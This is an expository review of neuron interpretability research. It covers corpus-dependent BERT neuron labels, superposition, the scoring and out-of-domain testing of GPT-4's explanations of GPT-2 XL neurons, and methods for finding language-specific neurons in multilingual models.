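Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global and dataset-level concepts using individual tokens as stand-ins. They took the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they divided the sentences in a corpus into five groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted each token in each group. They called a neuron–token pair monotonic if the token's count rose at every step or fell at every step.

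Within a single corpus, between 22.7 and 29.6 percent of pairs were monotonic. Chance alone would give 1.7 percent, because only two of the 5! = 120 possible orders of five random counts are monotonic. Single neurons therefore track the frequency of many words within a corpus, at least loosely.

Across all four corpora, only 1.9 percent of pairs were monotonic. It is tempting to compare this with 1.7 percent and conclude that almost nothing carries over, but that chance rate applies to one corpus. The useful question is how many pairs would be monotonic in all four if a trend in one corpus gave no information about the others. Multiplying the four single-corpus rates gives

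$$0.270 \times 0.227 \times 0.296 \times 0.278 \approx 0.005$$

or 0.5 percent. A global concept should also make a token's count move the same way everywhere. Multiplying the rates for rising counts, doing the same for falling counts and adding the results gives an expected 0.06 percent. The observed figure was 1.6 percent, about 25 times higher.

| Corpora | Monotonic in each | Expected if unrelated | Monotonic in the same direction | Expected if unrelated |
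|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and Quora | 9.2% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| Novels and Wikipedia | 9.9% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| QNLI and Wikipedia | 10.9% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.06% |

The observed figures are from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the expected ones are calculated from their single-corpus rates. Agreement is strongest between QNLI and Wikipedia, which is unsurprising because both contain Wikipedia text. When a pair was monotonic in both, the direction almost always matched.

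On average, each neuron has a consistent trend across all four corpora for about 15 of the 915 tokens. Only 5 to 7 percent of the trends found in any one corpus appear in the same direction in all the others. Many of the rest may be dataset-level, but some are probably global trends that failed a strict test. A token that occurs 100 times averages only 20 occurrences per group, so a little noise can put two neighbouring groups in the wrong order.

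The tokens that carry over also differ from the labels people wrote. "Can" was monotonic for 120 neurons, "is" for 99 and "are" for 98, and most of the other leading tokens were common verbs, pronouns and connecting words. These neurons may respond to tense, questions, some other aspect of form, or even sentence length. If the table uses raw counts, as its description suggests, a neuron that responds to long sentences would show rising counts for many ordinary words at once.

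Someone who reads only the top ten sentences could easily miss a global concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts in a corpus where each sentence expresses only one. The top ten might contain one sentence for each concept, so a reader would see no pattern. Real sentences usually express several concepts, so the top ten may also share something other than the concept the direction tracks.

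### More features than neurons

Many researchers would explain the changing labels more simply, by saying that the neuron responds to several unrelated things and each corpus reveals a different one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on a different interpretability illusion, attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity". The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still gives it as a main reason that neurons respond to seemingly unrelated concepts.

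It may seem odd that a model can store two features in one number without confusing them. Shi and colleagues give a small example. Let *f₁* and *f₂* each be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and store both as

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

A positive *h* means the first feature is present, a negative *h* means the second is, and zero means neither. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature independently occurs in 1 percent of inputs, both occur together once in 10,000 inputs. A network that stored the first feature and always treated the second as absent would make a mistake once in 100. Sharing therefore works well when features are rare, and it causes no errors if they never occur together.

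Features from different kinds of text seldom occur together, so they are good candidates for sharing a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a hypothetical model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Later parts of the model could use the context to tell which feature was present. Researchers who studied the neurons on only one of these kinds of text would find only one of each neuron's two features. Superposition could therefore produce neurons whose explanations depend on the corpus.

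The same study found some direct evidence of this kind of sharing in feed-forward neurons. For each of 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", it looked for neurons in the Pythia models that responded to the compound but not to either word in other phrases. For every compound, many neurons seemed to detect it almost perfectly on the test data. On a much wider range of text, those neurons also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

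The researchers also found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. This works because the neurons' other triggers differ, so only the shared phrase activates all three. The model can therefore use the three neurons together to represent the phrase precisely, even though none of them does so alone.

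### How could researchers tell these accounts apart?

A neuron can have several triggers even without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each feature has its own neuron. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the features remain at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both perfectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), another review, makes the same point about layers without a privileged basis, where each neuron can respond to a mixture of features even if there are as many neurons as features. BERT's final hidden state is such a layer, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* treats polysemantic coordinates there as expected with or without superposition.

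Mixed neurons can also be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random starting weights sometimes placed several features on one neuron, and they stayed there through training.

A researcher could test whether a neuron like 221 really has several triggers by measuring a label's precision on another corpus. For the Quora label "song meanings", they could find Wikipedia sentences that fit it and check how often the neuron's activation exceeds the cut-off set on Quora. If questions about songs are a real trigger, the neuron should still respond to them, so precision would stay about the same, as it did for the invented date neuron. Recall would fall because other triggers are more common in Wikipedia. If the label only described where Quora's extreme sentences happened to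 lie, precision should fall too.

The BERT study didn't report this test. A failure could mean that the neuron responded to the wording on Quora, since Wikipedia seldom phrases its sentences as questions. Repeating the test on Wikipedia's songs rewritten as Quora-style questions would help check this.

Clustering a neuron's activating passages is less helpful. Several unrelated clusters might indicate a polysemantic neuron, but BERT tends to group similar sentences, so an arbitrary direction could produce such clusters too. There is also no agreed rule for when clusters are unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons, which most people would call a single cutlery neuron with several facets.

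Even a neuron that passes the precision test on several unrelated labels could do so because of rotation or an accident of training. To establish superposition, researchers have to show that a layer carries more recoverable features than it has dimensions, which they can't do by studying one neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that this must be true of large models, since GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much rotation, accidents of training and superposition each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

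The best explanation probably depends on the kind of neuron. For BERT's coordinates, narrow corpora and a space with no preferred axes can explain most of the study's findings, including that neurons did no better than random directions. For feed-forward neurons, which have outperformed random combinations in at least one test, real polysemanticity seems the more likely reason for a label to change. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that both single-purpose and polysemantic neurons can form in small networks, though they were unsure how far this generalizes to real networks.

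### Do next-token neurons escape?

Some neurons may not look like several concepts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that neurons that promote one particular next word should behave consistently in any context, especially if researchers read the neurons' examples from a mixed corpus.

The argument works well for a neuron's effect on the output. The researchers identified these neurons by comparing their output weights with the model's vector for each token. These weights are fixed, so changing the corpus can't change which token a neuron is most closely associated with. But the study covered only 200 of GPT-2 Large's about 184,000 neurons, the 40 highest-scoring in each of the last five layers, and it left out tokens that aren't whole words.

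A description of what activates such a neuron is less reliable. The researchers studied one neuron that promotes the word "number" and traced its activation to attention heads, the parts of an attention block that bring in information from other tokens. One head activated the neuron in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another activated it in phrases like "passport number". Someone reading music journalism could reasonably explain the neuron as "chart positions", and someone reading official forms as "identification numbers". The description "promotes the word *number*" fits both cases but leaves out when the neuron activates.

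The mixed corpus offers less protection than it seems to. Across the 50 pairs of neurons and attention heads that the researchers checked, the top prompts most often spanned four of the Pile's component datasets, but that count doesn't show how evenly the prompts were spread. A neuron with 19 prompts from news articles and one from a legal document would count as spanning two datasets.

Even a very large mixed corpus can yield a narrow explanation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined a neuron in the smallest Pythia model over 300 million tokens of the Pile and found that it activated on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". Over 10 billion tokens from the same corpus, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were activations on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explainer given those 20 passages would probably describe a detector for a fragment of German.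 The extra text made the top examples less representative because it contained more instances of a rare and unusually strong trigger. This is only one neuron in a small model, and it isn't a next-token neuron.

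## Do the GPT-2 neuron explanations hold on text they were not written from?

The explanations hold only partly on new text. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best-scoring explanations on new text. On average, 64 percent of the sentences that fitted an explanation activated its neuron. Randomly pairing neurons with explanations gave results close to zero, so the explanations carried over to new sentences, but much less reliably than expected from their scores.

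Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a new label for the same BERT neuron each time they changed the corpus. Huang and colleagues instead kept the label and checked whether the neuron still matched it.

### How OpenAI wrote and scored the explanations

GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the five 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training text that activated the neuron most. Lee and colleagues report that these five came from a pool of 60,000 excerpts, but Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report the top 20 from a pool of 50,000 in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the project.

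OpenAI then used GPT-4 as a simulator, giving it the explanation but not the activations. GPT-4 predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random.

The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens in the ten excerpts. If *aᵢ* is the real activation on token *i* and *pᵢ* is the predicted one, the score is

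$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so GPT-4 only has to get the pattern right and not the size of the activations.

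Most neurons activate rarely, so ten random excerpts might contain no strong activation for GPT-4 to predict. Including top-activating excerpts solves this problem, but it also means half of the scoring set comes from the same narrow band of activations as the excerpts used to write the explanation.

Lee and colleagues describe the scoring excerpts as unseen, which would make the score a test on held-out text. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, say instead that GPT-4 predicted activations on "the same" sequences, though they may mean only that the sequences came from the same pool. Either way, all the text came from GPT-2's training corpus, so the score doesn't measure how well an explanation would hold on text from a different corpus.

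OpenAI also had a more demanding measure, called ablation scoring, which tests whether the predicted activations can stand in for the real ones while GPT-2 is running. Atkinson and Feucht give it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\,a = s(x)),\; m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\,a = \mu),\; m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here *m(x)* is GPT-2's set of probabilities for the next token. In the numerator, the researchers replace neuron *a*'s activations with the simulated ones, *s(x)*, and in the denominator they fix them at their average, *μ*. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as fixing the neuron at its average does. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation, which it found to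 be a reasonable substitute.

### What scores did the explanations get?

Most scores were low, with an average of about 0.15 according to Pichat and colleagues. At that correlation, the predictions account for only about 2 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.15² ≈ 0.02), compared with 64 percent at a correlation of 0.8.

OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. Even the larger count is only 0.6 percent of the 307,200 neurons. Scores tended to be lower in later layers, and most of the thousand highest were in early ones. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting.

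A low score can have causes other than a bad explanation from GPT-4. Explanations written by people also scored low, though higher than GPT-4's. Some neurons may have no short description, perhaps because they respond to many unrelated things. The simulator may also predict a neuron's activations poorly even when the explanation is accurate.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a score depends on the simulator, the model making the predictions, as well as on the explanation. Chen took 400 of the neurons, kept OpenAI's explanations and excerpts, and changed only the simulator. The average score was 0.125 with Llama-3.1-8B (a small open model), 0.160 with GPT-4's original predictions, and 0.197 with Jev (a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers).

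Chen also gave Jev the wrong explanations by shuffling them among the neurons, and Jev's average score fell to 0.017. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the neurons, at least on OpenAI's excerpts, though a rule that ignored the explanations and marked the five top excerpts as active scored 0.227. Jev's makers haven't disclosed its training data, which may include OpenAI's public dataset.

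OpenAI got much higher scores by explaining directions in a layer instead of single neurons. The researchers had GPT-4 explain a random direction, then adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the ones GPT-4 had predicted, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that many neurons score badly because they are the wrong thing to explain. But the procedure changes a direction to suit its explanation, so some of the gain might disappear on other text.

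### Testing the explanations on new sentences

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. If those failed, the 99 percent that scored lower would probably do worse. The researchers built one set of sentences to measure precision and another to measure recall.

To test whether words that fit an explanation activate the neuron, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 fitting words or short phrases and then write a sentence around each one. For "colour-related words", the list might include "green" and "silver". They counted an error against precision if the neuron's activation on a listed word was zero or below.

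To check whether anything outside the explanation activates the neuron, the researchers searched a large corpus for words and phrases that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. Any that didn't fit counted against recall. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. For explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly, they used a small program instead.

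Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. Explanations about a word's form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This makes sense because it is easier to say which words start with "an" than which are "related to technology".

Some of the errors are surprisingly basic:

| Explanation | Activated the neuron, as expected | Fitted, but didn't activate it | Activated it, but didn't fit |
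|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| Colour words | "violet" and "pink" | "magenta" | A sentence about someone opening a bakery |

The researchers found that a "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". The days it missed didn't have "on" before them. So the neuron seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern, "on" followed by a name, which days of the week often fit. If this is the neuron in the table, it can't respond only to that pattern, because the Wednesday sentence has "every" instead of "on".

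In diaries or meeting notes, "on" followed by a day of the week might be so common that "days of the week" looks like a perfect description of the neuron.

Other neurons responded both to what their explanation described and to its opposite. One had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "negligible" and "drastic" in a sentence about the pandemic's economic impact. The neuron activated about as strongly for large changes as for small ones. A better explanation might have been "the size or importance of a change".

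They inspected 100 explanations with recall errors and found at least six cases of this kind, where the explanation gives a narrow label to a broader concept, much like calling a neuron that responds to all titles a detector of paper titles. In most of the errors, the neuron instead activated on something coherent but unrelated to the explanation, as a polysemantic neuron would.

### How can a wrong explanation get a perfect score?

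All 300 explanations had scored at least 0.8, yet many failed on simple sentences. Huang and colleagues explain this with an invented neuron that activates only on "2000". If GPT-4 explained it as "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation would be wrong, and a test with equal numbers of each year would give a precision of 0.5.

OpenAI's score would probably miss the mistake. The five top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", and GPT-4 would correctly predict high activations there. The mistake can only matter if "2001" also appears somewhere in the scoring set, which will usually depend on the five random excerpts. If a fraction *n* of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

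$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

when *n* is small. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5 percent. The explanation would get a perfect score 199 times out of 200. Catching the mistake with 95 percent probability would take about 3,000 random excerpts.

Even if the scoring set contains a counterexample, the score may not fall much. Suppose each top excerpt contains "2000" once, the neuron's activation is 10 on those five tokens and zero everywhere else, and GPT-4 predicts 10 for both "2000" and "2001". If one of the random excerpts contains "2001" once, GPT-4 is wrong on one token out of 640, and the correlation is still 0.91. With two such excerpts it is 0.84. Only three or more bring the score below 0.8, and when *n* is one in 1,000, about one scoring set in 100 million has that many.

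The fraction *n* depends on the corpus. If a fifth of the excerpts in an archive of news from 2001 contain the year, at least one of five random excerpts will contain it 67 percent of the time. The neuron and its explanation haven't changed, but a mistake that was very hard to detect on general web text is now easy to detect. A high score on GPT-2's training text is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right about things that are rare there and common elsewhere.

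The research group EleutherAI makes a similar point about explanations that leave out context. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only in certain phrases, but the explanation mentions only the word. A simulator could mark "stop" everywhere and still get a high correlation, because the word is probably rare in random excerpts and the scoring set would seldom contain a case where marking it is wrong. This may be one reason OpenAI's researchers found that many explanations were too broad.

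Choosing explanations by score makes the problem worse. A wrong explanation can score well because the scoring set happens to contain none of its counterexamples. A researcher who keeps only the top 0.6 percent of explanations will keep many like this, and should expect the chosen explanations to do worse on new text than on the scoring set.

The score also didn't predict which of the 300 explanations would do best. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, and with 300 explanations, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a score can separate good explanations from bad ones over its whole range and still fail to rank the best ones. Huang and colleagues didn't test explanations that scored below 0.8, so their data can't show whether an explanation that scored 0.9 is more accurate than one that scored 0.3.

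### Was the re-test too strict?

OpenAI claimed only that a score of 0.8 meant an explanation accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested a stronger claim by counting any activation above zero. GPT-4 had seen only the neuron's strongest activations, so it may seem unfair to expect its explanation to account for weak ones.

This is a fair complaint about recall, but not about precision. Raising the cut-off doesn't change how many sentences fit the explanation and can only reduce how many of them count as active, so 0.64 is the highest precision these sentences could give at any cut-off from zero upwards. A sentence in which "Thursday" doesn't produce even a faint activation counts against the explanation at all of those cut-offs.

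A higher cut-off could improve recall if the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly are more alike than those that activate it less, and there is some evidence that they are. Pichat and colleagues took the 100 tokens with the highest average activations for each of the 12,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL's first two layers. They sorted each neuron's tokens by activation and used GPT-2's token vectors to measure how similar each token was to the next. Average similarity was 0.38 in one layer and 0.42 in the other, but rose to 0.48 and 0.55 among the most strongly activating tokens. The trend was statistically significant in only 33 percent of individual neurons in the first layer and 40 percent in the second.

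Huang and colleagues' results suggest that moving the cut-off wouldn't improve the explanations' scores much. In another version of the test, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the neuron's activation by a weight and adds a constant. With only one neuron, this amounts to choosing a new cut-off or reversing the direction of the test. Average F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. They didn't train the probe to maximise F1, so another cut-off might do slightly better, but a large improvement seems unlikely.

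The probe could also combine several neurons with similar explanations, which gave the following F1 scores:

| Neurons used by the probe | Chosen by explanation | Chosen at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

An explanation is clearly useful for finding one GPT-2 neuron that tracks a concept, since a neuron chosen this way does better than a random one. Explanations add little when choosing 16 neurons, because a probe can find nearly as much information in a random group. As in BERT, information about meaning seems to be spread widely across a layer. The single-neuron result is better than what the BERT study found for its coordinates, but the comparison is loose because that study used random directions and asked people to look for patterns.

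The average recall of 0.50 is harder to interpret than the precision because it depends on how many sentences of each kind are in the test. Suppose 13 of the 20 sentences written to fit an explanation activate the neuron. Adding 13 corpus passages that activate it without fitting the explanation gives a recall of 50 percent, and adding 39 gives 25 percent. The average recall therefore shows that unexplained activations were easy to find, but not that half of a neuron's activations on ordinary text fit its explanation.

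Another possible problem is that GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences used to measure precision. They are short and rather bland, such as "Time management is key to achieving success in any endeavor." GPT-3.5 also started from lists of one- or two-word examples, which could leave out context that an explanation specifies and make its measured precision too low. For example, OpenAI found neurons that respond to "together" only after "get". Checking the sentences by hand should have caught many such cases, though probably not all.

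The researchers built the held-out sentences around the explanations rather than sampling them from another natural domain. The sentences are also in bland modern English, which is fairly close to the web text that GPT-2 learned from. If anything, the explanations would probably do worse on legal contracts, computer code or Portuguese, but this experiment can't show by how much.

Vague wording causes errors whatever text the explanations are tested on. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". One describes "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only toppings. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. Removing ambiguous sentences helps, but somebody still has to decide what the explanation means. A broad reading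 tends to lower precision, because more inputs fit, and a narrow one tends to lower recall.

### Do the explained neurons affect what GPT-2 writes?

An explanation could predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if GPT-2 did not use the neuron, so Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons explained as representing a concept carry that concept to the output.

They used simple prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Given "The year after 2023 is", it should predict 2024. The researchers run the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, copy the activations of some chosen neurons, and put them into the original run. If those neurons carry the year, GPT-2 should now predict 2001. In symbols, for an original input *b* and another input *s*, the test is whether

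$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where *z* is the neuron's activation on *s*, *M* is the model's full set of internal values, the arrow means replacing the activation of neuron *a* with *z*, and *τ* picks out the answer. The share of input pairs that pass is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The tests covered numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals, with two tasks for each. Together these concepts account for about 27 percent of OpenAI's explanations. For each task, the researchers made 256 pairs of prompts and swapped the activations of 1 to 100 percent of a layer's neurons. They chose the neurons at random, by the scores of explanations mentioning the concept, or by how well the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test prompts.

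On most tasks, choosing neurons by explanation worked about as well as choosing them at random. The exception was numbers, where choosing by explanation beat random choice but did much worse than choosing by activation. The explanations would therefore usually not have helped someone decide which neurons to edit.

The neurons do affect the model's answers. Swapping a whole feed-forward layer often changed the answer, especially in the first layer. The 1,280 neurons in that layer that best tracked the concept, 20 percent of the total, accounted for 80 percent of the effect. But swapping a single neuron did not change the answer in the expected way on any task tested, so a single neuron may be too small a unit to label if the goal is to predict the model's behaviour.

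The comparison also favours the activations, because the researchers measured them on the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from other text. A neuron explained as "numbers" because of its behaviour on web pages might be inactive in a prompt about the length of a hiking trail. So the gap may partly reflect explanations that don't hold on new text, and not just neurons that GPT-2 doesn't use.

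The test provides little evidence about the explanations for rarer concepts. Time expressions account for 0.3 percent of explanations and plurals for 0.1 percent, but the smallest group the researchers swapped was 1 percent of the neurons. Unless neurons with those explanations were concentrated in the tested layers, most of the group must have had explanations about something else. The explanations did best on numbers, perhaps partly because numbers account for 13 percent of them. How common a concept is can't be the whole reason, though, because verbs account for 9 percent and showed no such advantage.

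### Attempts to write better explanations

OpenAI tried to fix overly broad explanations by having GPT-4 propose text that might contradict them. The researchers ran the text through GPT-2, and GPT-4 revised the explanations based on the activations. This raised scores. It also addresses mistakes like the one about "2001", because it tests rare cases on purpose instead of relying on random text to include them. But GPT-4 has to think of the right counterexample, and someone reading "days of the week" would have little reason to try "on Facebook".

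Lee and colleagues instead changed the layout of the top excerpts. One layout, plain text with a token list, raised the human ratings of GPT-3.5's explanations and cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Three other layouts put brackets around the strongly activating tokens, with or without a list.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the plain text and list raised the average simulation score from 0.096 to 0.125 on randomly chosen neurons, and from 0.242 to 0.293 on neurons that OpenAI's method had already explained fairly well. Adding activation values or brackets to the list didn't help GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, the scores on random neurons were 0.121 and 0.124, and the differences between layouts were not statistically significant overall.

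They also used 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI designed around a known answer. On these, the simpler layout produced explanations slightly closer to the right answer with both models, but the difference was barely significant because there were so few puzzles.

None of these tests would show whether an explanation works on only one corpus. The simulation scores came from OpenAI's procedure, the human raters judged explanations against activations that OpenAI had published, and another measure compared the new explanations with OpenAI's old ones. A better layout can help a model describe the excerpts it is shown, but it can't help the model find a trigger that is missing from them.

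A stronger explainer may also write a different explanation. Neuronpedia, a website that collects explanations of neurons, has two for one neuron in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to words for personal names or locations. GPT-5 described it as responding to mentions of a particular NBA player and to repeated numerals and patterns like ASCII art. Neither explanation has a score, so it isn't clear which is better. On a corpus of nineteenth-century letters, which are full of names but never mention NBA players, the first explanation would lead us to expect much more activity than the second.

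Some newer methods change the form of the explanation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a neuron several descriptions instead of one. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 XL's last layer has separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for indefinite articles. Separate descriptions should help with the unrelated triggers that caused most of the recall errors, but only if the text used to write the descriptions includes those triggers.

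Huang and colleagues would go further and replace ordinary language with something more exact, such as a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly uses a structured language to describe what activates part of a model. It also measures whether text generated from a description activates that part more than random text does, which is close to Huang and colleagues' test of precision. More exact wording would settle whether "periods" includes question marks, but an explanation that includes "Thursday" would still be wrong for a neuron that doesn't activate on that word.

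### Has anyone tried a second natural corpus?

No one appears to have published a test of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL explanations on a second natural corpus, such as fiction, legal text or code, with the explanations and activation cut-offs left unchanged. This is surprising because the model, the explanations and much of OpenAI's code have been public since 2023. Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for recall errors but didn't compare different kinds of text.

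High-scoring explanations are informative about new English sentences, but they also make many mistakes on them. Nobody has measured how often they hold in another domain. The BERT result can't be used to estimate this because it concerns a different kind of neuron.

Newer work on sparse autoencoders comes closer. Chen tested explanations of 49 features, which are directions that an autoencoder learned from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. When Jev predicted the features' activations on short snippets stored by Neuronpedia, the average correlation was 0.478. On longer passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, the average was 0.331, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Shuffling the explanations reduced the average on the longer passages to 0.013, so the real explanations were still useful there.

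The features that did well on the snippets also tended to do well on the longer passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This suggests that a score can help identify the better explanations even when its size isn't reliable. The drop in the average score could come entirely from how the passages were chosen and cut, because the two sets differed in length and in how many inactive passages they included. Chen also didn't set out to compare domains.

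The choice of corpus seems to affect such scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Chen reports that settings in the procedure for explaining and scoring features, such as the corpus and the examples drawn from it, changed the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. They also changed which features ranked highest. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which features have good explanations simply because they sampled different text.

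## Which neurons respond only to one language or one kind of text?

Some neurons activate on most German text and almost no English text. Others are similarly specific to French, the programming language Go or American patents. These neurons rarely activate on other kinds of text, so an explanation based on that text has almost nothing to describe, and a neuron that is active in one corpus can look dead in another. Researchers have found thousands of these neurons in multilingual models, but many seem to respond more to how a language is written than to the language itself.

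### Finding language-specific neurons by entropy

The usual method comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) and goes by the name of language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It ignores how strongly a neuron activates and counts how often. Tang and colleagues ran text in several languages through a model and recorded, for each feed-forward neuron and each language *k*, the share of tokens *pₖ* on which the activation was above zero. They divided each share by the total over all languages and took the entropy of the result:

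$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the total. Suppose a neuron activates on 40 percent of tokens in one language and on 2 percent in each of four others. Dividing each rate by their sum, 48 percent, gives shares of 0.83 for the first language and 0.04 for each of the others, so the entropy is about 0.68. Equal rates in all five languages would give an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61.

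The score depends only on the ratios between the rates. A neuron with rates of 0.4 percent and 0.02 percent would also score 0.68, though it hardly ever activates. Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model. They then selected the neurons with the lowest entropy from those that passed, aiming for 1 percent of the model's neurons.

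In LLaMA-2-70B, a large open model from Meta, the threshold was 0.515, so even the 40 percent neuron in the example would fall short. A neuron that responded only to one German suffix would also fall short. Language-specific neurons in this sense activate on more than half of all tokens in some language, so they are quite different from the narrow detectors that most neuron explanations describe.

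The neurons LAPE selects can belong to more than one language. A neuron that activates on 40 percent of tokens in two languages and 2 percent in three others has an entropy of 0.97, well below the five-language maximum of 1.61. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE treats such a neuron as specific to each of its languages. In LLaMA-2-70B, the method selected about 23,000 neurons, but the counts for individual languages sum to about 34,500, so each neuron counted towards 1.5 languages on average.

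*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score also depends on which languages a researcher includes. For example, a neuron might activate on 40 percent of tokens in Danish, Swedish and Norwegian, and on 2 percent in each of four unrelated languages. If Danish is the only Scandinavian language in the set, the entropy is 0.68 and the neuron appears specific to Danish. Adding Swedish and Norwegian raises the entropy to 1.35, and the neuron may no longer count as specific to any language.

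### How many are there, and what do they control?

Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. Of LLaMA-2-70B's 2.29 million neurons, they found 836 specific to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 specific to each of Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They suspect that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the model's training text. Another possible reason is that English names and phrases appear in text of every language, which would raise the entropy of any neuron that responds to English.

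The counts vary even more in *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), which applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B using mostly web text in 21 languages. At the 1 percent setting, it found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese. Swedish had only about 380, and 290 of those were also Danish neurons. Languages with non-Latin scripts generally had more neurons and shared few of them with Latin-script languages, a hint that the method may be detecting writing systems.

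Switching off the neurons specific to a language damages the model's output in that language. Tang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B answer the same questions in each language, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. With the Chinese neurons set to zero, the average score for Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons left it at 4.18. Because the questions were translations of each other, differences in subject matter can't explain why the Chinese score fell most.

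Switching off one language's neurons often harms related languages too. Switching off the French neurons cut the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as low as the 2.01 caused by switching off the Spanish neurons, so "French" is a doubtful name for that set. Tang and colleagues also print an answer the model gave after losing its Simplified Chinese neurons. The answer mixes English with Traditional Chinese characters, so in this example the model could still write some Chinese but had trouble with Simplified characters.

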